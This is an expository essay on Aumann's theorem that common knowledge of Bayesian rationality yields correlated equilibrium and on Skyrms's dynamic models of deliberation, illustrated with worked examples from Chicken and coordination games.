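# Skyrms on correlated equilibrium and the dynamics of rational deliberation

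## Aumann's theorem: from Bayesian rationality to correlated equilibrium

In "Correlated Equilibria and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation" (*Erkenntnis*, 1989), the philosopher Brian Skyrms asked why rational players should end up in any equilibrium. This is a basic question in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Skyrms combined a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann had published two years earlier with a model of deliberation in which thinking about what to do changes the odds of what everyone will do.

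### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game in matrix form consists of some players, the acts open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of acts. With two players it fits in a table. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell holds Row's payoff followed by Column's. Here is the game of Chicken, with the numbers Aumann used:

| | Column yields | Column is aggressive |
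|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row is aggressive** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and chosen independently, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Chicken has three such equilibria. In two of them, one player is aggressive and the other yields. In the third, each player randomises, yielding with probability 2/3. Yielding and aggression have the same expected payoff against such an opponent, 14/3 or about 4.67, so nobody gains by switching. (Skyrms's later paper on conventions misprints this figure as 4 1/3.) In this third equilibrium, the players collide and get nothing one time in nine.

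In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) found the usual reason for playing one's part in a Nash equilibrium weak. Row should play a certain act because Column will play the matching one, but Column has reason to do that only if Column expects Row's act, and so on. Aumann wrote that this will sound to many people like "a plain old circular argument". The problem is worse in Chicken, which has three equilibria, because the reasoning doesn't indicate which one to expect.

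Bayesians also complain that rationality, as they define it, makes no reference to equilibrium. On their view a rational person has probabilities for anything they are unsure of, including other people's choices, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the payoffs of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, reports that Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey observed in the early 1980s that no standard of Bayesian rationality prescribes what to believe about the other players' choices. Aumann thought Kadane and Larkey had overlooked that a rational player must take into account how the others are reasoning about them.

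Philosophers also disagree about which probabilities belong in an expected utility. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theorists judge it by how good the world is likely to be, given that one performs it. The two views can disagree in a prisoner's dilemma between people who think alike. Suppose both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. A player's own cooperation is then good evidence that the other will cooperate, so an evidential decision theorist expects about 2 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, and cooperates. A causal decision theorist defects, because cooperating doesn't cause the other to cooperate, and defecting gives the player more whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* works through a case of this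 kind, in which switching from conditional to causal probabilities reverses the recommendation.

### Correlated equilibrium

Nash's players choose independently. Aumann dropped that requirement in an earlier paper, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), which is mainly about what happens when people base their choices on events whose odds they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. In a review of the paper fifty years later, Forges and Ray (2024) point out that Aumann treated agreed odds only as a special case, and that Rosenthal, not Aumann, first used the term "correlated equilibrium".

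It helps to imagine a mediator, as Skyrms (2023), in *Quasi-Conventions*, does. The mediator picks a cell of the table by lottery and privately suggests to each player their act in that cell. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player hears only their own suggestion. A correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts in which each player, told only their own act, does best to perform it. A traffic light does roughly this job at a crossroads. (If players had to commit themselves before hearing anything, the condition would be weaker, and the name for that is coarse correlated equilibrium.)

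Write p(j,k) for the probability that the lottery picks act j for Row and act k for Column, and h(j,k) for Row's payoff in that cell. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every act j that the mediator might suggest and every alternative q,

Σₖ [h(j,k) − h(q,k)] · p(j,k) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Column's acts k, and if the matching condition holds for Column. Dividing through by the total probability of the suggestion j turns the p(j,k) into Row's odds on Column's acts, given what Row has heard. So the inequality compares obeying with switching to q, at the same odds on Column in both cases. That is a causal comparison: switching alters Row's payoff but not the news Row has about Column. It follows that no correlated equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma contains any cooperation, however alike the players are.

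Now suppose the game is Chicken and the lottery gives probability 1/3 to every cell except 0,0. If Row is told to yield, Column is equally likely to be yielding or aggressive, so Row expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from aggression. If Row is told to be aggressive, Column must be yielding, so Row gets 7 from obeying and 6 from yielding. The same holds for Column, so neither gains by disobeying. Each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than the 14/3 from the mixed equilibrium or the 4.5 from tossing a coin between the other two Nash equilibria.

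The improvement depends on the players not learning each other's instructions. A player told to yield would turn aggressive if they knew the other was yielding too. This limits how often a mediator can tell both to yield. Suppose the lottery gives that outcome a probability above 1/2 and splits the rest between the two outcomes in which only one player yields. A player told to yield is then confident enough of the other's yielding to turn aggressive, so the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. At exactly 1/2 it still is, and each player averages 5.25.

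### The theorem of 1987

So far the mediator looks like a piece of equipment that a few games have and most lack. Aumann's theorem does away with it.

Aumann's model has a finite set of states of the world. Each state completely describes everything that any player might be unsure about, including what every player does. Each player has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. The player knows which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish the states within it. Players know their own acts, so a player's act is the same throughout any one cell. Before receiving different information, the players share a single probability distribution over the states, called a common prior. Every player is rational at every state, meaning that no other act has a higher expected payoff given the player's cell. Under these assumptions, the distribution of the players' acts is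 a correlated equilibrium.

Rationality at every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality: everyone knows that all players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If no state contains an irrational player, no player can think that someone might be irrational, or that anyone else might think so.

Aumann called the proof "embarrassingly easy". Suppose a player departs from their acts by a rule of the form "whenever I would do j, I do q instead". Within one cell the player's act is fixed, so the rule prescribes a single substitute, and because the player is rational, that substitute has no higher expected payoff in that cell. Averaged over all the cells, weighted by their probabilities, the rule therefore does no better overall. This holds for every such rule and every player, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. The common prior matters because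 the averages must use the same probabilities for every player. With different priors, there would be no single distribution to serve as the equilibrium.

The converse also holds. Given any correlated equilibrium, let the states be the outcomes of the mediator's lottery and let each player's cell specify only their own act. Following the mediator's recommendation is then rational at every state. So common knowledge of rationality with a common prior is compatible with every correlated equilibrium of a game. In Chicken, these include the equilibrium in which Row always yields and the one in which Column always yields, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

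In Aumann's model, the state of the world includes each player's choice, and some readers will object to this. Aumann replied that the states describe the situation for an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose, and that the players are still free to choose. On his account, players judge what the others will do from the information that led to their own choice. They don't treat the choice itself as evidence about the others, which would be evidential reasoning. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, regards this as an extra assumption that Aumann left implicit, namely that a player's opinion of the others stays the same across all the acts the player considers.

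Players in the model don't randomize. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, each player knows which side of their own coin they will show, and the probability of 1/2 is the *other* player's opinion about that choice. On this view, Nash's mixed equilibria are a special case in which players act as if they always knew what the others believe about them. Correlated distributions also allow for players who don't know this. For example, if the cells in the top row of a table have probabilities 0.3 and 0.3, and those in the bottom row 0.3 and 0.1, Row will think Column's two acts equally likely after hearing "top" but will put them at 3/4 and 1/4 after hearing "bottom". Column can't tell which of these opinions Row holds.

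With three players, correlation can exist solely in one player's beliefs. Aumann gives the example of two people who went to the same business school. They act separately, but a third person who doesn't know what the school teaches will expect them to do similar things. In one of Aumann's games, the first two players can match in either of two ways. If they match, the third gets 2 by playing safe, or 3 by betting correctly on which match it will be. While the third thinks both matches equally likely, a bet has an expected payoff of only 1.5, so the third plays safe and all three get 2. No mixed Nash equilibrium of that game gives anyone more than 1.

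### Must rational players share a prior?

Aumann conceded that the common prior was the one element of the model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. He defended it by arguing that probabilities differ from tastes. We can sensibly ask an expert about probabilities, but not about what our tastes should be, and we criticise people who let their wishes influence their estimates. People with different information may reasonably disagree, but Aumann thought that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for doing so.

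The other part of the case was what happens without the assumption. In this game Row's gain is always Column's loss, and the table gives Row's payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees Row at least 1, and Left guarantees that Column loses no more than 1. Sensible players should therefore choose Top and Left, which is the only correlated equilibrium. But suppose the players have different priors over the four cells containing a 9, and each assigns probability 1/3 to each cell they would win and 1/6 to each cell they would lose. Row then expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 from Middle, compared with 2 from Top. Column's calculation is the same, so both players expect +3 even though their payoffs always add up to zero. Each is maximising expected utility and knows that the other is too.

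Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that common knowledge of rationality by itself yields only correlated rationalizability. An act is correlated rationalizable if it is a best reply to some beliefs about what the others will do, where those beliefs allow only acts that are themselves best replies to some such beliefs, and so on. Middle, Bottom, Centre and Right all qualify, because each player can always suppose that they have outguessed the other.

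Critics have doubted whether the common prior means anything. Gul (1998), whose argument Hédoin sets out, asked in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* when the players are supposed to have held it. If there was an actual earlier time, before anyone learned anything, nothing guarantees that the players agreed then, and they would have needed to assign probabilities to their own future acts. If there was no such time, the players have only their present beliefs, about acts and about one another's beliefs, and the prior is a notational device. Aumann answered that the earlier stage could be hypothetical, and that a common prior follows if people with the same information have the same probabilities and update by Bayes' rule when they learn more. Hédoin calls this defence purely formal, since its first premise restates the common prior assumption.

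That criticism seems right, and Hédoin has a better one. There may be a correct probability that a lottery ticket will win, on which reasonable people converge. But the correct probability that Bob will yield depends on his beliefs, including his beliefs about Ann. Ann can rely on a rule for fixing priors only if she thinks Bob relies on it too, and Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee that he does. Hédoin would replace the common prior with symmetric reasoning, in which players draw the same conclusions from the same situation and expect each other to do so. The resulting models look just like Aumann's, but the players in them may agree more because they belong to the same community than because they are rational.

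The assumption also has awkward consequences. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Economists have used similar reasoning to derive that people should not trade on differences of opinion about what an asset is worth, but as Hédoin notes, people on financial markets do trade on them. Yet the assumption would be hard to refute by questioning people about their beliefs. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) covers finite models in which the players' priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. For any such model and any finite number N, there is another model with a common prior in which the players have the same beliefs as in the first, the same beliefs about beliefs, and so on up to N levels. So the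 players of the zero-sum game could share a prior and still expect +3 each, with a thousand levels of knowledge that both are rational, but their rationality could not be common knowledge, which requires such levels without end.

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, tried to derive the common prior from something more basic. They took Bruno de Finetti's test of rationality for one person, which is to avoid any set of bets that together are certain to lose, and applied it to a group. A player who chooses strategy j over q shows willingness to accept a side bet that pays j's payoff minus q's. An outside observer may take the other side of such bets with every player. An outcome is *jointly coherent* if no collection of these bets wins the observer money at that outcome without risking a loss at some other. Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly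 coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The proof uses linear duality to show that either the observer has a winning set of bets or some distribution satisfies the correlated equilibrium inequalities and gives the outcome positive probability, but not both.

The zero-sum game illustrates this. The observer bets with Row on Middle or Bottom against Top, and with Column on Centre or Right against Left. In any of the four cells with a 9, the winner collects 9 − 2 = 7 from the observer and the loser pays 9 + 2 = 11. The observer keeps 4, and loses nothing in any other cell. Yet each player expects, by their own odds, to gain 1 from the bet.

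This foundation assumes less than Aumann's. The players need only act *as if* they shared some prior, and nobody has to know what it is or even to have exact probabilities. But the argument requires the group, and not just each player, to avoid sure losses. Neither player has accepted bets that are sure to lose. The sure loss appears only when the two accounts are combined, and it isn't obvious why Row should care about the total. Nau and McCardle acknowledge that a weaker standard, on which each player avoids such losses individually and everyone knows it, leads back to correlated rationalizability. Anyone who doubted that rational people must share a prior can equally doubt that they must protect the group from arbitrage.

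Even with a common prior, Aumann's model leaves out how players decide what to do. Each state already specifies everyone's acts, and the theorem describes the pattern of those acts from an observer's point of view. Aumann did notice that players get some of their information by reasoning about how the others reason, as when they work out that nobody will use an act that is worse than another whatever happens. But he sets this aside by comparing it to astronomy, where the relationship between the motions of Uranus and Neptune matters, not which of them is taken as given. That is enough for an observer but not for a player who is still deciding, because the player doesn't yet know their own act and the model has no step at which they find out. Skyrms's project, as described in its grant record on Grantome, a database of research grants, was about this stage, when deliberating about a decision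 produces new information that bears on it.

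## Skyrms's model: deliberation as a process that can reach equilibrium

Skyrms treated deliberation as a calculation that can change its own inputs. In an easy decision, a person works out the expected utility of each act and takes the best one. In a game between two players, Row and Column, Row may also learn something about Column from the calculation. If aggression looks good to Row, it probably looks good to Column too, which makes it a worse idea, so Row has a reason to calculate again. *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation* (Skyrms, 1992) describes a loop in which the decision maker starts undecided, calculates, moves towards the better acts, and recalculates using what the last calculation showed. The probabilities change through thinking alone, without any new observations. Skyrms called this "dynamic probability", a term borrowed from the statistician I. J. Good.

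Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, traces the work to 1982, when Skyrms compared causal with evidential deliberators. "Deliberational Equilibria" followed in 1986. The 1989 article cites Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier on Hobbes, David Lewis on convention, Thomas Schelling on conflict and John Maynard Smith on fights between animals, which suggests that Skyrms meant to apply the idea widely. Skyrms (1990) gives the fullest version in the book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, which also discusses nuclear deterrence. Harper explains the book's model step by step, as does Pacuit (2012) in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*.

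### Making up one's mind by degrees

An undecided agent gives some probability to each of their possible acts. These probabilities are the agent's state of indecision, a best estimate of what they would do if they had to stop thinking now. If act Aᵢ has probability pᵢ and expected utility U(Aᵢ), the status quo is worth

U(SQ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · U(Aᵢ).

This is what the agent could expect from choosing at random with those probabilities, although nobody in the model has to toss a coin.

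After each calculation the agent adjusts the probabilities. Skyrms left the exact rule open but required it to *seek the good*. It may raise the probability of an act only if that act has a higher expected utility than the status quo, and it must raise the combined probability of all such acts, if there are any. (In the 1989 article Skyrms thanks Michael Teit Nielsen for finding a flaw in an earlier wording.)

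Skyrms's deliberator moves gradually towards the best act instead of choosing it at once. Pacuit explains that an agent who thinks more feedback might change the decision would be incoherent to act without waiting for it. Good had proved that a Bayesian does best to look at free information before choosing, and Skyrms's book generalises that theorem. Thinking isn't free, so the computer versions of the model stop once the remaining gains are small enough.

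The book concentrates on two rules. The Nash rule comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. An act's *covetability* is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't: cov(A) = max(U(A) − U(SQ), 0). The new probability of A is

p′(A) = (k · p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov),

where the sum runs over all the agent's acts. The positive number k is the "index of caution", and the larger it is, the more slowly the agent's mind changes.

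The Darwin rule comes from Maynard Smith's evolutionary games, in which strategies that do better than average spread through a population. Here they spread through one person's intentions:

p′(A) = p(A) · U(A) / U(SQ).

Under the Darwin rule, an act worth 10% more than the status quo becomes 10% more probable. The rule doesn't work with negative payoffs, and adding the same amount to every payoff slows it down. It also can't raise an act's probability from zero. If both players in Chicken are certain to yield, either could get 7 instead of 6 by being aggressive, but the Darwin rule multiplies zero by 7/6, which is still zero. The Nash rule would give aggression some probability. So the Darwin rule fully seeks the good only when every act has a positive probability, and deliberators who use it should start from such a state.

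### Calculating for the other player too

The agent also has probabilities, y, for things outside their control. In one round, the adjustment rule replaces the state of indecision, x, with x′, and some feedback process replaces y with y′. If neither x nor y changes, the agent is at a deliberational equilibrium.

Skyrms showed that such an equilibrium exists whenever the rule seeks the good and the feedback is continuous, meaning that small changes in x and y never make y′ jump. With continuous feedback, a full round under the Nash rule is a continuous map from the set of possible pairs (x, y) into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one pair unchanged. At that pair no act beats the status quo, so any other rule that seeks the good has no probabilities to raise and also leaves the pair unchanged.

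In a game, a player can't control the other players' acts, and in Skyrms's feedback process each player updates forecasts of those acts by emulation. Row knows Column's starting probabilities and rule, so Row works through Column's calculation and adopts the result as a forecast. Column does the same for Row. If the starting probabilities, the rules and the practice of emulation are all common knowledge, so are the new states of indecision, and the players can repeat the process.

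Pacuit (2015), in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, applies this to Ann and Bob, who want to eat together but have different tastes. Eating Indian food together is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, eating French food together is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. Ann starts with a probability of 0.2 of choosing the Indian restaurant, and Bob with 0.9. If each chose the best act given the other's starting probability, Ann would go to the Indian restaurant to meet Bob, Bob would go to the French one to meet Ann, and both would eat alone. Under the Nash rule with k = 50, the first round moves Ann only to 0.22 and Bob to 0.88. (Pacuit prints these figures for k = 1, but k = 1 would give 0.66 and 0.40.) Bob's probability of choosing the Indian restaurant falls until Ann's passes 2/3, then rises, and they eat together at the Indian restaurant.

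Skyrms's main result is that, under these assumptions, all the players are at deliberational equilibria exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. At a deliberational equilibrium, no act looks better to a player than the status quo, so the player's state of indecision is a best reply to their forecast of the others. Emulation makes that forecast match the others' actual states, so each state is a best reply to the rest, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

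Harper's claim that a rule which seeks the good "will lead to" an equilibrium is too strong. Suppose the winner in matching pennies gets 1 and the loser 0. The player who wants the coins to match starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, and the other player starts with 0.6. Under the Darwin rule, their probabilities of heads go to 0.6 and 0.6, then 0.69 and 0.5, then 0.69 and 0.31. The only equilibrium is at 0.5 and 0.5, and the players circle it at a growing distance.

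### Deliberating about Chicken

In Aumann's version of Chicken, if the other player yields with probability q, yielding has an expected payoff of 2 + 4q and aggression has one of 7q. If both players start with a 0.5 probability of yielding, yielding is worth 4, aggression 3.5 and the status quo 3.75, so the Darwin rule raises the probability of yielding to 0.5 × 4/3.75 = 0.533. The table shows deliberation from this starting point and from one in which Row is slightly more inclined to yield.

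| Round | Even start: each player yields | Uneven start: Row yields | Uneven start: Column yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.632 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.660 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.685 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.709 | 0.516 |

From the even start, the players approach the mixed equilibrium, where each yields with probability 2/3, and near the end each round closes about a seventh of the remaining gap. From the uneven start, both players initially become more likely to yield. But once Row's probability of yielding passes 2/3, aggression is the better act for Column, so Column becomes less likely to yield. In the end, Row yields and Column is aggressive.

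The same thing happens from any uneven start in which both acts have some chance. If Row's probability of yielding is p and Column's is q, each round multiplies Row's odds of yielding by (2 + 4q)/(7q) and Column's by (2 + 4p)/(7p). When p is larger than q, Row's multiplier is larger, so the gap in their odds keeps growing. The player who starts out more likely to yield ends up yielding and gets 2, while the other gets 7. A reputation for stubbornness is therefore an advantage, but the starting probabilities are inputs to the model, which doesn't explain how a player acquires such a reputation.

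The choice of rule can also matter. In one of Harper's games, Row can comply with a threat or defy it, and Column can stand firm or back down. If Row complies, Row gets 0.5 and Column gets 1, whichever option Column chose. If Row defies the threat, Row gets 1 and Column gets 0.5 when Column backs down, but both get 0 when Column stands firm. In one equilibrium, Row complies for fear that Column will stand firm, even though Column would do better by backing down if Row defied the threat. Starting from even odds, the Darwin rule leads Row to defy and Column to back down. Harper maintains that it does so from any starting point where the probability of Column backing down is above zero.

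That isn't right. If the probability of defiance starts at 0.1 and that of backing down at 0.01, one round cuts the probability of defiance to about 0.002 and the next cuts it almost to zero. Column, expecting compliance, has hardly any reason to change strategy, and Row ends up complying. Pacuit notes that in a similar game the Darwin rule can lead to the bad equilibrium but the Nash rule can't. Under the Nash rule, the probability of defiance falls so slowly that Column keeps becoming more likely to back down, until defiance becomes Row's better option.

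### Where correlation could come from

Under the model's rules, emulation from a known start can never produce a correlated equilibrium that isn't also a Nash equilibrium. Each player's next state depends only on numbers that both players already have, so neither learns anything that the other doesn't. At every round, the probability of a pair of acts is therefore the product of the separate probabilities. The lottery that gives 1/3 to every cell of Chicken except the collision doesn't have this form. Each player yields 2/3 of the time in that lottery, as in the mixed equilibrium, but players who did so independently would sometimes collide.

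An outside observer who doesn't know the starting point will see the players' choices as correlated. An observer who thinks Row and Column are equally likely to be the one who starts out more inclined to yield will expect one of them to yield and the other to be aggressive, without knowing which. Pacuit reports that Skyrms made a similar argument about coordination games, in which the players only need to match. Ann and Bob know each other's initial probabilities, but a philosopher who has only a probability distribution over them should be certain that Ann and Bob will settle on one of the pure equilibria. Skyrms offered this as an explanation of how a convention can arise without communication, with precedent and salience influencing where the players start. A signal that both players see beforehand, such as a traffic light, could have the same effect by shifting their starting probabilities.

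In these cases the observer gets a mixture of Nash equilibria. Every such mixture is a correlated equilibrium, as Aumann points out, but some correlated equilibria are not such mixtures. The 1/3 lottery is one of these, because it gives the two players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium of Chicken, and the average total payoff of a mixture can't exceed that of the best Nash equilibrium.

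Players need private information to go beyond the mixtures, and the model can be extended to include it. Let a mediator run the 1/3 lottery, and suppose both players know how each would start deliberating after either suggestion. Neither is told which suggestion the other has heard, so each has to emulate the deliberation that would follow each one. Suppose each player starts with a probability of 0.8 of obeying. A player who has heard "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "be aggressive", and so has an even chance of yielding. Yielding is then worth 4 and aggression 3.5, so the Darwin rule raises the probability of obeying to 0.82. A player who has heard "be aggressive" knows that the other has heard "yield". Aggression is then worth 5.6 and yielding 5.2, so the probability of obeying rises to 0.81. Over further rounds both probabilities approach 1, and the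 players' acts come to follow the lottery.

But if the players start at 0.5 whatever they hear, 0.5 becomes 0.533 after either suggestion, and they move to the mixed equilibrium as if there were no mediator. For the suggestions to matter, the players must start out expecting each other to take some notice of them, because deliberation can strengthen that expectation but, in this example, can't create it.

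### Ratifiability and Aumann's inequality

Philosophers reached the condition for correlated equilibrium by another route. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory was evidential, and it gave what Jeffrey came to regard as wrong answers when an act is evidence about something it can't affect, as in Newcomb's problem. In 1983 he proposed that agents should choose ratifiable acts, which still look at least as good as their alternatives on the supposition that one has decided on them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made this precise. Let the states K be facts that the agent's acts don't influence, and let V(B & K) be the payoff of act B in state K. Then

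U(B | A) = Σ pr(K | A) · V(B & K)

is the value of doing B, at the odds the agent would have after learning that they will do A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

In a two-player game, Row's states are Column's acts k. In the earlier notation, with p(j) for the total probability that Row does j, act j is ratifiable if, for every alternative q,

Σₖ h(j,k) · p(j,k)/p(j) ≥ Σₖ h(q,k) · p(j,k)/p(j).

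Multiplying both sides by p(j) and moving everything to the left gives Aumann's inequality. So a correlated equilibrium is a shared distribution in which every act with positive probability is ratifiable for the player who would do it. This equivalence depends on the players' acts not causing one another. If switching to q would make Column switch too, the right-hand side would need different probabilities.

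Skyrms remarks that ratifiability plays a key role in Aumann's proof, although Aumann didn't isolate the concept and had no contact with the philosophers discussing it. Skyrms's "ratifiability lemma" makes that role explicit. Suppose an agent is about to receive one of finitely many pieces of information, will update on it and will then take the best act. If the agent knows this, and knows which act each piece of information would lead to, then they already know that they will do something ratifiable. Learning only that they will do A amounts to learning that one of the pieces of information leading to A has arrived. Since A is best given each of those pieces separately, it is also best given that one of them has arrived.

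Skyrms allows that the information could come from "just sitting and thinking" rather than from an experiment, so the lemma connects Aumann's theorem to deliberation. If all the players are in this position, no player would gain by departing from the act they learn they will do, and by each player's own probabilities they are in a correlated equilibrium. If they also share those probabilities, it is a correlated equilibrium in the ordinary sense, and if they already know what they will do, it is a Nash equilibrium.

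The lemma also supports Aumann's claim that players judge the others by the information behind their own choice, not by the choice itself. In the lemma, the act only stands for that information, and choosing differently wouldn't change the information the player had received. In Aumann's model, a player's own act matters mainly for working out what the *others* believe about that player. An evidential reasoner, by contrast, would compare U(A | A) with U(B | B), using different probabilities for each act. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* defines an equilibrium for players who reason this way and uses it to explain behaviour that looks out of equilibrium by Nash's standard.

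An act that is ratifiable at the start of deliberation may stop being so before the end. Skyrms proved that if the chosen act remains ratifiable until the moment of decision, and the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously, then the act maximises expected utility at that moment. But sometimes no act is ratifiable. Skyrms imagines a mean demon who predicts what the agent will do and attaches a penalty to that act, 50 for the first act or 100 for the second. The act the demon doesn't predict carries no penalty, so an agent who had settled on one act would prefer the other. Such an agent can't have all the self-knowledge that Skyrms's result requires. If the agent doesn't know how they would break a tie, they can still know that they will maximise expected utility, but only by giving the first act a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. Each act then has an expected penalty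 of 33⅓, and the agent has no reason to move towards either.

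## Objections to the model and attempts to repair it

Skyrms's model takes the players' starting probabilities as given. In Chicken, these probabilities determine which player yields. That may be harmless, since neither player has a better claim to the payoff of 7. Harper objected that in other games, ordinary starting probabilities can lead players away from the sensible outcome.

### Starting points

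Harper's example is a game from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Row can choose A, which ends the game, or L or R. If Row doesn't choose A, Column has to guess whether Row chose L or R.

| | Column guesses L | Column guesses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses A** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| **Row chooses L** | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
| **Row chooses R** | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

When each player's options start out equally likely, A is worth 0.6 to Row, and L and R are worth 0.5 each. The Darwin rule raises A's probability from 0.333 to 0.375 and lowers the other two to 0.3125. Since L and R stay equally likely, Column never has a reason to favour either guess, and Row's probability of choosing A approaches 1. The Nash rule also leads Row to A. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but Harper argued that rational players would choose L.

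Suppose the game has a rational solution and Column can work out Row's part in it. Row's part can't be R, because Column would guess R and Row would get 0.2 instead of the 0.6 from A. So if Column gets to guess, Column should infer that Row chose L. Row can foresee this and get 1 by choosing L. Column's inference is the weak point, because if A were the solution, Column would get to guess only if Row had departed from it, and a player who has made one mistake might have chosen R. Still, this kind of reasoning seems relevant to the choice, and deliberation that starts from even odds leaves it out.

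By then Skyrms had proposed another rule, in a 1991 paper on inductive deliberation. It treats each round of thought as an observation. A player works out which act is currently best for the other player and counts it as if the other had just performed it. If an act has come out best in n of N rounds, and the other player has m acts, its new probability is

(n + 1) / (N + m).

From even odds this rule also leads to A, as Harper pointed out. But it responds much more strongly to a slight preference. Suppose Row starts with a probability of 0.34 for L and 0.33 for each of the others. Guessing L is then slightly better for Column, and a single count raises the probability of that guess from 1/2 to 2/3. Since L is better than A for Row whenever that probability exceeds 0.6, Row switches to L and the players stay there. Under the Darwin rule, the same start still leads to A, because Column's probability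 of guessing L rises so slowly that it is only about 0.51 by the time Row has practically ruled out L.

A slight preference for R leads the counting players to A, so the outcome still depends on where they start, even under the new rule. Harper suggested using two of Skyrms's theorems to avoid this dependence. If counting players start by giving every act some probability and approach a limit, that limit is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives no probability to a weakly dominated act, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. No equilibrium of Harper's game uses R, so the players can delete it. Guessing R is then weakly dominated for Column, and once the players delete that too, L is Row's best act. This is the answer Harper wanted, but it comes entirely from deletions the players make before they start deliberating.

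### Whether deliberation is a kind of learning

Harper also questioned whether the Darwin rule with emulation is a form of ordinary belief revision. Jeffrey had a rule for cases in which experience changes a person's probabilities for some propositions without making any of them certain. The person keeps the probabilities conditional on those propositions and recalculates everything else. Harper took the propositions to be Row's own acts and tried the rule on the earlier game in which Row complies with a threat or defies it. In one round, Row's probability of defying goes from 0.545 to 0.624, and Row's probability that Column will back down goes from 0.692 to 0.782. Let x be the probability that Column backs down if Row defies, and y the probability that Column backs down if Row complies. If both stay fixed, then

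0.692 = 0.545x + 0.455y and 0.782 = 0.624x + 0.376y,

which gives x ≈ 1.2. No probability can be that high.

Skyrms had already answered in the 1990 book that Jeffrey's rule needn't apply to deliberation, because there "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". Skyrms appealed instead to results about "black-box" learning, which give conditions for changes of probability to be coherent without specifying what produces the changes. (The usual condition is that a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later.) Harper replied that this leaves each round of deliberation as a black box. But the first round of the same game suggests that Jeffrey's rule was the wrong test. Row's probability of defying stays at 0.5 in that round, while the probability that Column will back down rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Row has learned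 something from working through Column's calculation, not from a change in Row's own intentions.

Another of Harper's objections is harder to answer. Suppose Column decides only after seeing Row defy. Backing down is then clearly better for Column, and after one round the Darwin rule, in Skyrms's version for such games, makes Column certain to back down. Row has nothing more to learn, yet Row's probability of defying climbs through 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and is still only 0.995 after eight rounds. Skyrms had justified gradual movement on the grounds that new information might arrive. Harper thought that when none can, the model needs a rule for taking a shortcut.

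### Correlation that arises in thought

Skyrms originally assumed that players treat each other's acts as independent. Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Endogenous correlated equilibria in noncooperative games*, argued that rational players have no a priori reason to do so. Vanderschraaf and Skyrms (1993) had already connected correlation with deliberation in *Deliberational Correlated Equilibria*, and the counting rule makes this connection easy to see.

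The Dirichlet rule is the general form of that rule. It gives each possibility a positive starting weight α. After N rounds, a possibility that has come up n times has probability (n + α)/(N + β), where β is the sum of all the weights. Large weights make a player slow to change their mind. With three or more players, a player can apply the rule to each opponent separately or to combinations of the opponents' acts, and the two methods can give different forecasts.

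Suppose Ann and Bob are walking towards each other down a corridor. Each can keep to the north or south side, and each gets 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they collide. Both start with a weight of 1.5 on the other going north and 1 on the other going south. Each therefore gives the other a 0.6 probability of going north, finds south better, and adds a count for the other going south. The weights are now 1.5 and 2, so both find north better. They keep switching together and collide in every round they imagine, even though their forecasts of each other approach 1/2, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

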